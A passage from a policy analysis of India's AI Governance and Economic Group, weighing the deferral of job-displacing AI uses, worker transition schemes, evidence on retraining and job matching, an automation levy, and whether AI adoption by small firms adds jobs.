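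Holding AI back may also protect people who have jobs but make it harder for others to find their first. If the government allowed a company to automate only when it dismissed nobody, the company would shrink its workforce by not recruiting, and graduates would have fewer jobs to apply for. Even in the paced version of the call-centre example, a school-leaver misses out on each vacancy that goes to a displaced agent. Nageswaran could answer that his eight million jobs are mostly for newcomers, and that a call centre which keeps its staff for longer also keeps hiring. The AIGEG could meet the objection by setting conditions for any pilot on recruiting beginners as well as on dismissals.

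Some of the disagreement would disappear if AI companies built different products. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on ‘pro-worker’ systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) reports on a paper that argues AI will add to inequality and job losses unless the industry shifts towards tools that complement workers. India has limited influence over what foreign laboratories build, but it can choose what it buys from them.

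On balance, there is a good case for deferring some AI uses, but not for a general slowdown. Deferral makes sense where the jobs are concentrated in one place, the customers are Indian and the productivity gain is small. It also needs an end date and a plan for using the time, because a town that does nothing during a two-year deferral will face the same layoffs when it ends.

### What could make "defer" effective

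Public procurement is the easiest lever, since the government can decline to buy. The Survey describes access to public contracts, government data and national AI programmes as the state's most effective lever, and proposes making firms' eligibility depend on rules about data and accountability. The AIGEG could add a condition on jobs. For example, a company that wanted to run a railway helpline with AI might have to show where the current staff would go. Such a condition would not affect a private firm that sells nothing to the government and doesn't need its data.

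Sector regulators have authority over private firms. The central bank could require lenders to keep a person in charge of loan refusals, because it is partly responsible for fair and sound lending. It would have a weaker basis for stopping a safe, accurate system only to protect clerks' jobs, because it is not responsible for employment in banks. The AIGEG would also have to persuade the central bank from outside, because no regulator has a seat on the group.

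Subsidies for computing power are better at speeding up good uses than at stopping bad ones. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, gives start-ups and researchers cheaper access to AI chips. It could offer the crop-advice developers more of this support and the call-centre developers none. But withholding support would not affect a bank that rents a finished model from an American company at the market price.

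Only a law could make "defer" binding on private firms in general. In March 2024 the government issued an advisory that told companies to get permission before deploying certain AI models in India, then withdrew it after sharp criticism, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). An official suggested that an agency other than MeitY was responsible for the advisory. When MeitY created the AIGEG two years later, the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) noted that the government still preferred not to have a dedicated AI law.

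That position has since changed. On 23 October 2026, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warrant a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). His ministry's consultation paper is overdue, and he has not mentioned the three labels in his announcements about it.

ThePrint's opinion article *India’s AI group is a coordination committee* (2026) calls for a council under the Prime Minister with "real authority". Such a council could settle disputes between ministries more easily than the AIGEG can but, like the AIGEG, it would need a statute to stop a private bank from installing software.

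### Official use so far

As of 6 December 2026, no public record showed the AIGEG labelling any use of AI "deploy", "pilot" or "defer". The closest equivalent is a spending plan. Aryan reported that in April officials expected the group to direct most funding to a limited number of uses in health, farming and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months. They also expected regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. In effect, this would be a short "deploy" list with some pilots, starting in fields where AI is less likely to displace anyone because India is short of specialists.

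India's national scheme that guarantees paid work to rural households will use AI to look for irregularities and analyse trends, but not to approve or reject projects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026). The AIGEG could make the same distinction by giving one system two labels, such as "deploy" for advice and "defer" for decisions.

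Private companies are investing in AI without waiting for these labels. Indian firms' investment in AI rose by 119% in a year, while only 22% of them had proper systems for governing it, according to Jha (2026), in *India's Enterprise AI Investment Jumps 119%, Governance Measures Lag Behind*. Until the AIGEG publishes an enforceable classification, private firms can in practice treat every lawful use of AI as "deploy".

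## Helping workers change jobs and spreading the use of AI

Private companies can ignore a "defer" label, but the AIGEG can still prepare for what happens to their staff. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told it to develop "mitigation strategies and transition plans" but did not say what either should contain. India already has several schemes that a plan could draw on, though most were designed for other purposes and they differ widely in whom they cover.

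Many proposals combine support for displaced workers with efforts to spread the use of AI. A course in AI tools can serve both aims, but the two usually help different people. A clerk who has lost her job needs an income and a job opening, while a shopkeeper who wants to use AI needs a tool that works and is worth its price. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a framework from the American think tank Brookings, sorts policies into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Going by the names, buffers protect the incomes of workers who lose their jobs, and shifts move them into other work. Spreading AI among small firms does not directly do either.

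### What workers can claim now

The table covers the main national schemes. "Retrenchment" is the legal term for ending a worker's job for reasons other than misconduct, such as a reduced need for staff.

| Measure | Who qualifies | What it gives | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSkills Prime | Anyone who registers | Online courses in AI, data analysis, cybersecurity and similar fields | About 1.9 million sign-ups and 340,000 completions by mid-2025 |
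| PMKVY, the main national scheme of short courses | Mostly young people and others seeking work | Free training and a certificate | Over 10 million certificates since 2015, few of them in AI |
| Retrenchment compensation | Workers with at least a year's service | Half a month's wages per year of service, plus a month's notice or pay | Employees of formal firms, excluding managers |
| Worker re-skilling fund | Retrenched workers | Half a month's wages, once | As above |
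| Employees' State Insurance | Insured workers on low wages who lose their jobs | Half of wages for a limited time | Over 30 million insured people |
| Social security for platform workers | People who find work through apps | Insurance, health care and similar benefits, but no unemployment pay | About 7.7 million gig workers |

Fewer than one in five people who signed up for FutureSkills Prime, a joint project of MeitY and Nasscom, had finished a course by mid-2025. That figure may overstate the problem, since signing up takes a few minutes and some people learn what they need without finishing. The larger concern is that the courses prepare people for software and data jobs, which are near the top of the rankings of exposure to AI. A displaced clerk who retrained as a junior programmer could end up competing with AI again.

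The re-skilling fund comes from the Industrial Relations Code, one of four labour codes that the government brought into force on 21 November 2025. The Press Information Bureau's *India's Labour Reforms* (2025), published that day, presented the codes as a source of simplification, security and growth. The employer pays 15 days' wages into the fund for each worker it retrenches, and the government passes the money to the worker within 45 days. The fund does not provide training itself, and the worker can spend the money on a course or on other things, such as rent. For most private companies, the state government has to set up the fund, so the payment also depends on the state having done so.

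Two exclusions matter greatly in the technology industry. The code's definition of a worker leaves out people in mainly managerial jobs and supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees a month, so it would not cover many of the middle and senior staff that Tata Consultancy Services cut in 2025. The code also does not count a resignation as retrenchment, so an employee who resigns at a manager's request may lose her claim to the fund and to the compensation.

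State insurance is the closest thing India has to unemployment benefit. It covers people who earn no more than 21,000 rupees a month, a ceiling set in 2017, at workplaces with ten or more employees. One scheme pays people who lose their jobs through retrenchment or closure half their wages in the first year. Another pays half of average earnings for up to 90 days, once in a lifetime, but the insurance corporation had extended it only to 30 June 2026. Both generally require two years of insured work. About 30 million people are insured, or roughly 5% of India's workers.

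Platform workers are a newer category in Indian law. The Code on Social Security lets the government require apps to contribute 1–2% of their yearly turnover, capped at 5% of what they pay their workers. Under draft rules from December 2025, a person would qualify after working 90 days in a year for one app, or 120 days across several. A home-repair app with a yearly turnover of 1 billion rupees that pays 600 million of it to 20,000 workers would contribute 10–20 million rupees, or 500–1,000 per worker per year. That could buy accident insurance, but it would replace less than two weeks of a worker's average earnings from the app.

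The reach of this scheme is also uncertain. Gupta and Singh date the figure of 7.7 million gig workers to 2024, but NITI Aayog estimated it for 2020–21 and expected rapid growth, so the number is probably higher now. Far more people, over 310 million, have registered on e-Shram, the government's database of informal workers. But Gupta and Singh point out that "registration is not protection". Officials can use the database to direct payments only if there is money to fund them.

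### What the agent and the electrician would receive

The call-centre agent in Gurugram, who earned 30,000 rupees a month, lost 168,000 rupees over the year because she was out of work for four months and then took a pay cut. Suppose she had worked for the insurer's contractor for four years and it retrenched her without notice.

How much the agent receives depends on how her pay is split between wages and allowances. The labour codes base most payments on "wages", which exclude allowances such as rent and travel. To stop employers from calling nearly everything an allowance, the codes add back any excluded pay above half of the total, so an employee's wages are at least half of her pay. Trilegal (2026), an Indian law firm, expects this to raise the cost of wage-linked benefits at companies that pay large allowances. If half of the agent's pay is allowances, her wages are 15,000 rupees a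 month.

That figure is below the insurance ceiling of 21,000, although her full pay is above it. If the insurance corporation applies the new definition, she may have become eligible when the codes took effect. But she could not have two years of contributions before November 2027, so she would get no unemployment benefit in 2026.

The table compares her with a lower-paid colleague, whose pay is all wages and who has had insurance throughout. The colleague also spends four months out of work and then accepts a 20% pay cut. Amounts are in rupees.

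| | Agent, retrenched | Insured colleague, retrenched | Agent, if she resigns | Electrician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay before | 30,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Pay in place of notice | 15,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Compensation for four years | 30,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Re-skilling fund | 7,500 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| State insurance | 0 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total received** | **52,500** | **110,000** | **0** | **0** |
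| Income lost in the year | 168,000 | 112,000 | 168,000 | 24,000 |
| Share of loss covered | 31% | 98% | 0% | 0% |

The two retrenched women did the same job for the same length of time, yet one recovers almost all of her loss and the other less than a third. The difference comes from how the employer divided up their pay and when each woman joined the insurance scheme, and has very little to do with AI or need. If the agent resigns, she may still get something under her contract, but the codes give her nothing as a retrenched worker.

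The electrician receives nothing because he has no employer and is still working, so the law does not recognise that he has lost anything. If he finds some of his customers through the home-repair app, he might qualify for public health insurance, which covers up to 500,000 rupees of hospital treatment a year for his family. That would be very valuable if one of them fell ill, but it would not replace the income he loses when his neighbours put off repairs.

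He could take a free PMKVY course. If he works 25 days a month, he earns 800 rupees a day, so ten days of training would cost him 8,000 rupees in lost work, a third of what he lost in the year. PM Vishwakarma, a national scheme for traditional trades, offsets part of such losses by paying trainees 500 rupees a day. It covers 18 trades, including carpenters, masons and tailors, but not electricians. An AIGEG plan could recommend adding trades to it, which would be simpler than creating another scheme.

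Gupta and Singh write that displacement means destitution for Indian workers because the country has no unemployment insurance "of any meaningful scale". That is too strong for workers who have insurance but about right for most of the workforce. Their comparison with an American call-centre worker, who can claim benefits and use public retraining, is fair but applies only to people who lose a whole job. Most informal workers affected by AI are more likely to lose part of their income.

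### Does retraining raise employment?

The usual measure of a training scheme is its placement rate, the share of trainees who get a job. India's Comptroller and Auditor General reported in December 2025 that about 41% of people certified through PMKVY's short courses and special projects had found placements. In the records the auditors checked, more than nine in ten participants had missing or invalid bank details, which makes it hard to find out what happened to them later.

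A placement rate doesn't measure what the training achieved, because some trainees would have found work anyway. If 41 out of 100 trainees get jobs, and 38 out of 100 similar people without training do too, the course has helped three people. Researchers can measure this difference with a randomized trial, in which they offer the course to applicants chosen by lottery and compare them with those who weren't chosen.

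Pushkar Maitra and Subha Mani used this approach for a six-month course in stitching and tailoring for women in poor parts of Delhi. Six months after the course, women offered a place were 6 percentage points more likely to have work than those who weren't. They worked about 2.5 more hours a week and earned 150% more, though average earnings were very low to begin with. The gains were still there after 18 months. This is encouraging for a plan that includes informal workers, since many of the women worked for themselves.

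Most schemes achieve less than the one in the Delhi trial. In a 2017 review of trials in developing countries, the World Bank economist David McKenzie found that vocational training typically raised employment by about 2 percentage points, so two of every 100 people offered training got a job they would not otherwise have had. If a course costs 20,000 rupees per person, each additional job costs 1 million rupees, compared with about 333,000 at the Delhi trial's 6 points. The AIGEG should therefore choose carefully which courses it supports, and enrolment numbers are a poor guide.

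Better information about jobs can help trainees without making the course longer. In a government programme for poor rural youth in Bihar and Jharkhand, Bhaskar Chakravorty and colleagues gave randomly chosen training groups two sessions about the jobs on offer, including pay and living conditions. Trainees in these groups were nearly a fifth more likely to stay in the jobs where the programme placed them. The sessions seem to have worked partly by letting people with unrealistic hopes leave early, so the places went to those who wanted the jobs.

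All of this evidence comes from people who were starting out or had little paid work. A dismissed accounts clerk of 45 differs from them because a new occupation may not value her experience and she can't easily live on a trainee's income. The American economist Benjamin Hyman studied workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, comparing applicants for retraining whose cases went to more lenient or stricter officials. Those who were accepted earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years. But they gave up income during the training, and the programme also paid extended unemployment benefits. An Indian worker with 7,500 rupees from the re-skilling fund could not afford to give up income for as long.

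None of these trials tested retraining for people displaced by generative AI. Skills taught now have to remain useful after the next few models come out, which was not a concern for the tailors in Delhi. This favours courses in work that AI can't yet do, such as the nursing and electrical jobs in the Economic Survey's proposals. It also favours short courses, because less is lost if the forecast behind a course is wrong.

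### Job matching, and the number of vacancies

Matching schemes tell people about vacancies and employers about candidates. In the best-known Indian trial, in the early 2000s, the economist Robert Jensen paid for recruiters to visit randomly chosen villages within reach of Delhi and help young women get jobs in outsourcing, the industry that AI now threatens. Hardly anyone there had known about the jobs before. After three years, women in those villages were more likely to be working or in further training, and less likely to have married or had children, than women in the other villages. Recruitment worked because call centres were short of staff, so sending displaced agents to the same employers today would probably achieve much less.

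A job portal alone can reduce employment for a time. Erin Kelley, Christopher Ksoll and Jeremy Magruder gave some graduates of Indian vocational courses access to an online portal. Some of them held out for better offers and worked less in the short run. The effect faded as those offers failed to appear. If the AIGEG uses India's National Career Service, which is also a job portal, in a transition plan, officials should tell users how many suitable jobs there are and what they pay.

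Matching can also help one job-seeker by displacing another. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested intensive help for young, educated job-seekers in 235 areas of France, and varied the share who received it. Those who got help were more likely to find a steady job at first, but part of this gain came from taking jobs that others would have got. This displacement was greatest where the labour market was weak.

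The back-office town, with 6,000 displaced agents and 300 suitable vacancies a month, is such a market. A perfect matching service would fill each month's 300 vacancies quickly, but after the first month 5,700 agents would still have no job. To get them into work sooner, somebody has to create vacancies in the town or help people leave it.

Helping people move can be cheap. In northern Bangladesh, Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak offered poor rural households $8.50, about the price of a bus ticket, if one member went to look for seasonal work. The offer led 22% of households to send someone who would otherwise have stayed, and it improved what families ate. A much larger version of the programme later did not have the same effect. Moving from a small town to Hyderabad would also cost far more than a bus ticket, because of deposits, school fees and the loss of childcare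 from relatives. Such a move may therefore be a very poor option for a mother of two, even if it is sensible for a single graduate.

The evidence supports using job matching and training mainly where employers have vacancies. Elsewhere, workers have to rely more on income support, which in India is weakest for the people who need it most. A plan could start by addressing the resignation problem, which requires no new scheme. The labour ministry could treat a resignation during mass staff cuts as retrenchment unless the employer shows that it was voluntary, although this might require amending the law.

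### Who would pay

A month before the government created the AIGEG, Gupta and Singh proposed an "automation levy". A company that automates more than 10% of its Indian workforce through AI would pay 2% of the resulting productivity gains into a national fund for reskilling and transition. They argue that the firms that gain from automation should bear its costs, which now fall on the people who lose their jobs.

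The rate is far too low for that purpose. In the back-office town, a human agent costs 25,000 rupees a month and the software 10,000, so replacing all 6,000 agents saves 1.08 billion rupees a year. Two per cent of that is 21.6 million, or 3,600 rupees for each displaced agent. Paying the agents half their wages for the ten months they wait on average would cost 750 million. That is about 70% of the company's first-year savings, though the savings continue after the support ends.

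The 10% threshold creates other problems. A company with 600,000 employees could replace 59,000 of them and pay nothing, while a firm of 20 would owe the levy after replacing three. Companies that shrink by not recruiting could say they had replaced nobody. A New York bank that replaced its Indian contractor with software would have no Indian workforce to count. A levy on each retrenchment, collected through the existing re-skilling fund, would be easier to administer. But it would make it more expensive to retrench formal employees, and some firms would respond by hiring fewer people or using contractors.

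Their second argument for redistribution is that lost incomes will shrink the market Indian companies depend on. In their example, 30% of 150 million exposed workers lose 15% of their income. If those workers earn 15,000 rupees a month, the loss comes to about 1.2 trillion rupees a year. That is a large loss for the roughly 45 million households affected, but well under 1% of national household spending. The case for income support is therefore much stronger as a way to help those families meet their expenses than as a way to prevent a collapse in demand.

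The paper's training target is also unrealistic. Gupta and Singh recommend reskilling 10 million workers by 2026, the year they were writing, but report that current AI-focused courses reach fewer than 200,000 people a year. Training 10 million at that rate would take more than 50 years. They also propose social protection for displaced informal workers, a legal right to reskilling, and a requirement that the government provide basic protection before large-scale automation reaches sectors that employ many poor people. This last proposal goes beyond helping workers change jobs. It would in effect delay automation, and would have the same enforcement problems as "defer".

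A February 2026 assessment of India's readiness for AI recommends a national platform with targeted training, financial support and certificates, according to Outlook Business' *AI Report Flags Job Disruption Risks, Recommends National Workforce Transition Platform*. The priorities would be manufacturing, logistics and gig work, which is useful because the debate concentrates on software. Ajay Kumar Sood, who holds a seat on the AIGEG as Principal Scientific Adviser, attended the assessment's launch.

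India already has portals for vacancies, for informal workers and for digital courses. Connecting them would save a displaced worker from registering three times, but the financial support matters more, and it is the part that needs a budget. The platform would also need the skills ministry to cooperate, and ThePrint points out that the AIGEG cannot compel it to. The Finance Ministry could influence training indirectly by paying for courses according to how many trainees are still in work a year later. Training companies would then have a reason to keep track of trainees, but also to turn away people who are hard to place.

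### Five suggestions on adoption

In May 2026, the business news channel NDTV Profit published an article with five suggestions for the AIGEG. A short summary that appears to be based on it, muddhadeshka's *India's AI Push Must Focus on Workforce Readiness*, lists three of the suggestions without naming an author. It credits them to an "economic group", which readers could easily take to mean the AIGEG, but nothing connects the suggestions to the committee's own work.

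One suggestion is to strengthen digital public infrastructure, the shared systems India provides for services such as identity checks and payments. These let a small business take digital payments without building its own system, and similar systems for AI could also lower its costs. But AI errors are harder to spot than failed payments, because an answer can be wrong in ways a shopkeeper won't notice. A shared AI system would need testing in each language and trade, and somebody would have to be responsible for its mistakes.

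Another option is to form AI task forces for individual sectors. They would cost little, and they could bring in people who know what a textile inspector or a loan officer does, an expertise the group lacks. But India set up a task force on AI and work in 2024, and it has produced no visible report. To do better, new task forces would need deadlines and a duty to publish.

The third is to invest in education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This is expensive and would not help a clerk who loses her job next year. It is also slow, since a pupil who starts the science stream at 16 may not graduate as an engineer until 22. Gupta and Singh estimate that India already produces about 1.5 million engineering graduates a year and that fewer than 15% of them have meaningful skills in AI. This suggests that the problem is more what colleges teach than how many students they have.

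The summary argues more broadly that India's success depends on prepared workers, consistent policy across the states and the use of AI beyond large companies. It recommends incentives, awareness campaigns and accessible tools to help small firms, farms, clinics and schools adopt AI. It treats reskilling as a way to prepare people for a market with more AI, but does not address how they would support themselves in the meantime.

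The World Bank's *WDR2026 Concept Note*, the plan for its yearly report on development, similarly includes support for entrepreneurs who adapt AI to local needs, through competition policy, government procurement and other fiscal tools. It also includes broad skills that would help people use AI and adjust when it disrupts their work. For India, procurement may be the most practical of these, because a state health department that buys a good diagnostic tool in Marathi creates a market for it without persuading thousands of clinics one by one.

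General subsidies would be much harder to afford. India has 79.2 million small non-farm establishments, and a subscription of 500 rupees a month for each would cost 475 billion rupees a year, more than four times the IndiaAI Mission's budget of 103.7 billion. Gupta and Singh's proposal to subsidise AI tools for farmers and rural enterprises would therefore have to be selective, but the government does not yet know which businesses would benefit.

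The newest initiative could help answer that question. On 24 September 2026, Business Standard's *India-based research policy lab launched at UNGA to promote pro-worker AI* (2026) reported the launch of the India-based Institute for Human Flourishing. The entrepreneur Ravi Venkatesan founded it, Urvashi Aneja runs it, and its backers include the Rockefeller Foundation and Schmidt Philanthropies. It plans a "Livelihoods Lab" to demonstrate ways for people and AI to work together, and an observatory to track workers' experiences. It will also develop an index covering agency, dignity, capability and economic security.

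S. Krishnan, who convenes the AIGEG, welcomed the institute and stressed the need for rigorous evidence on informal livelihoods, so the institute's findings have a clear route to the group. The value of those findings will depend on how the lab runs its demonstrations. A project that gives keen volunteers a new tool and a lot of attention will nearly always look successful. If the lab chose participants by lottery from those willing to take part, it could measure the effect on their earnings by comparing them with those who missed out, whom the observatory could follow.

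In its commentary on AI and jobs, ICRIER identifies slow training and the low uptake of new skills, especially among informal workers, as existing gaps. It also asks whether AI will widen or narrow them, a question that advocates of adoption tend to skip. The answer depends on who can use AI. If only better-educated shopkeepers can, wider adoption could leave the others worse off than if nobody had adopted it.

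### Does wider adoption create jobs?

The official case for spreading AI is that it will raise both output and employment. The Press Information Bureau's *AI@Work* (2026) describes AI as an engine of growth for India's digital economy, investment and jobs. Small firms have a lot of room to improve. According to WorkerWeb's newsletter *India's Labour Economy*, workers in micro, small and medium enterprises produce only 14% as much as those in large ones. Informal workers contribute nearly half of GDP, according to NITI Aayog's *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025), although they make up about four fifths of the workforce.

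The newsletter's employment figures should be treated with care. It says that 329 million people work in these enterprises, making up 62% of non-farm employment. But India has about 351 million non-farm workers, so 329 million would be 94% of them, and 62% would be 218 million.

As with the lawyers in the earlier example, higher output per worker adds jobs only if demand grows faster than output per worker, and one business's extra sales may come from its neighbours. Suppose a town has ten print shops, each with five workers and 100 orders a month. One shop starts using AI to design wedding cards and signs. Each of its workers can now handle 25 orders a month instead of 20, and its lower prices bring in 60 more orders. The shop now needs 6.4 workers to handle its 160 orders, so it hires.

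Whether the town gains depends on where those 60 orders came from:

| Extra orders taken from the other nine shops | Workers at the adopting shop | Workers at the other shops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 45.0 | 51.4 |
| 28 | 6.4 | 43.6 | 50.0 |
| 50 | 6.4 | 42.5 | 48.9 |

In every case the shop that adopted AI can truthfully report that it led to more jobs there, even though the town as a whole loses a job when 50 orders are taken from competitors. This is a reason to be careful with surveys of adopters. A survey of more than 770 Indian companies in four industries, by the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, and the World Economic Forum, found that adopting new technology had more often than not required them to hire. The survey predates today's AI, and it didn't count jobs at the firms that lost customers to the adopters. Growing companies are also more likely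 both to hire and to buy new technology.

A trial in Kenya provides better evidence on whether AI helps small businesses at all. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of small entrepreneurs an AI adviser, built on GPT-4, that they could consult through WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to their sales and profits. Those who had been doing well before the trial did 15–20% better, while those who had been struggling did around 10% worse, apparently because they asked about harder problems and got less useful advice. Models have improved greatly since then and might now give better answers. But the owner of a struggling business may still lack the money or experience to act on good advice, and giving everyone the same tool could widen the gap between stronger and weaker businesses.

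For ordinary employees, the gains in output are clearer. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved most. If the number of calls stayed the same, the company would need about 13% fewer working hours. Customers would have to call or buy about 15% more for employment to hold steady.

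Workers may not share in the gains either. In a trial at garment factories in Bengaluru, Achyuta Adhvaryu, Namrata Kala and Anant Nyshadham found that training in communication and other soft skills made women considerably more productive but raised their wages by only about 0.5%, so the factories kept most of the benefit. Workers with few other employers to choose from have little power to ask for more, and that would hold for gains from AI as well. IANS's *AI is a game-changer, but fallout for job market needs deft handling* (2026) makes a similar point from history, that technological revolutions do not always bring broad prosperity straight away. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%.

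The strongest evidence for the optimists comes from an earlier technology, the fast internet that undersea cables brought to Africa. Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen found that employment rose in the places the cables' networks reached, including among less educated people, with little sign that the jobs had moved from elsewhere. Some of the growth came from new firms and exports. The internet connected businesses to customers they could not reach before, so total demand for their work increased.

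AI could do the same for some Indian businesses. A weaver who can answer enquiries in German may sell to people who would never have bought from anyone in her town, and she would then need help with the weaving. A translation tool is therefore more likely to create jobs than a tool that lets a print shop do its neighbours' work with fewer people. The same test applies to services that India lacks. If AI lets a nurse in a district without doctors treat more patients, she meets demand that nobody was serving, so few people are likely to lose their jobs.

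The AIGEG could use this distinction to decide which AI tools to subsidise. It could favour tools that bring in customers from outside the area or provide something people currently go without, and introduce them in randomly chosen towns first. Officials would then compare total employment and earnings in those towns with the rest, including at businesses that did not adopt AI. Counting only new jobs at the subsidised firms would miss the effects on the nine other print shops.
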